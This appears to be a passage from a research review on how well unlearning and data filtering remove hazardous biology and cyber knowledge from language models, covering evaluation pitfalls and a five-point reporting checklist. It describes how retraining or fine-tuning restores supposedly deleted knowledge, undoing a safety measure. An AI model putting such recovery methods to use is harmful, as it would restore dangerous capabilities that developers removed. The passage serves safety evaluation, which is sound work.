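A model can sometimes answer a question without having stored the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed texts on dual-use biology from their data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models had never trained on such texts, but they performed well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could use the information in it.

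Partial knowledge can also raise scores on multiple-choice questions. If general biology lets a model rule out two of the four options, it will average 50% by guessing between the other two. Some of the 64.3% that Intern-S2 scored after the deletion may reflect ordinary biology and good test-taking rather than hazardous facts. Measuring how much would require a comparison with a model that never trained on the hazardous texts.

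This limits what any removal method can achieve. At best, deletion produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, and such a model can still reason and use facts supplied in the prompt. Roland and colleagues argue that removal is still useful because the developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous material in prompts, and because supplying that material takes computation and effort. The developer can no longer monitor all prompts once anyone can download the weights.

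### A lost capability can also mislead

The opposite error is to conclude that a deleted block contained a capability because the capability disappeared with it. Removing the three "super experts" discussed earlier ruined a model's mathematical ability, and removing a single attention head from small Llama models lowered their WMDP scores almost to chance, but neither result shows where the knowledge was stored.

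In an extreme example from the REX experiments, gradient ascent on Qwen3.5 lowered the biology score to 25.0%, which is chance, but it also lowered MMLU to 28.1% and GSM8K to zero. The model had lost almost all its abilities, including the ability to show what it knew.

A milder collapse is easier to miss. In the cybersecurity experiments, a variant that also trains on general text lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP score from 57.6% to 36.9%, while its scores on three general multiple-choice tests stayed within four points of the original model's. But its score on GSM8K, which requires written-out solutions, fell from 85.8% to zero. Jin and colleagues caught this case because they counted a method as collapsed if the model scored below half of the original on any of the three multiple-choice tests or GSM8K.

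Zhuang and colleagues compared DeepSeek models that had about the same WMDP score after unlearning. The model scored 51.0% on MMLU when they edited only the top expert, and 35.5% when they also edited four shared experts. Shared experts help process every token, so we can learn little about hazardous knowledge in particular by damaging them.

A relearning test can also be misleading if the model has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Its accuracy on the unwanted subject rose by 17 points, but its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55% in the same run, so the retraining had mainly repaired the model rather than recovered hidden knowledge.

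Setting a component's output to zero can also do damage by itself, as Hanna and colleagues warned. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main experiments with the component's average output in place of zero. Deleting an expert together with its row in the router avoids this problem, because the router picks another expert in its place and the routing weights still add up to 1.

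### What a removal claim has to report

Five kinds of evidence would cover the failures described here:

1. A random-ablation control of the same size, preferably with blocks that the model uses as heavily for some other purpose.
2. The score against chance, given separately for the deletion and for every later step, such as a cleanup.
3. General competence, measured on several tests that include written answers, with neighbouring subjects listed separately.
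4. A relearning test that puts the edited model beside one that never trained on the data.
5. Results in several task formats, since a low score in one may reflect only the format.

Jin and colleagues reported the first three, although they ran the random control on only one model and one subject. Their fine-tuning test compared REX with the original models and with other unlearning methods, but not with a model that never trained on the hazardous texts. They measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

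Retraining has repeatedly restored knowledge that models seemed to have lost. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearned models scored 0% on a set of facts. After retraining on a tenth of the facts, one model answered more than 60% of the others correctly, and harmless retraining also restored the target knowledge in most models. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model in four places to suppress a memorized secret. Direct retraining restored the secret in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model, so the edits gave essentially no protection.

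Any competent model can learn a subject from scratch, so an edited model's recovery should be compared with the learning of a model that was never trained on the data. If the edited model recovers no faster, it is simply learning the subject anew. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest how much resistance to expect. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, while several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Training a second frontier model just for comparison would be expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could apply a removal method to an unfiltered model and compare the result with its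 filtered counterpart.

The rise in score during retraining is a poor measure by itself. After Qwen3.5 was unlearned with a method called NPO, its score went from 76.4% to 76.0% during fine-tuning. It recovered nothing only because NPO had removed so little. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods that start from nearly the same accuracy, and uses the final score on held-out questions to judge how much knowledge returned.

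The ranking of methods can also depend on the test format. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, but filtering gave lower scores in a format that didn't list the options, where the filtered models were at chance. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, also had models write free answers to common health questions, and found them a tenth as likely to be correct. Written answers are closer to what a person seeking dangerous help would ask for, so multiple-choice scores alone omit the most important test of whether a capability was removed.
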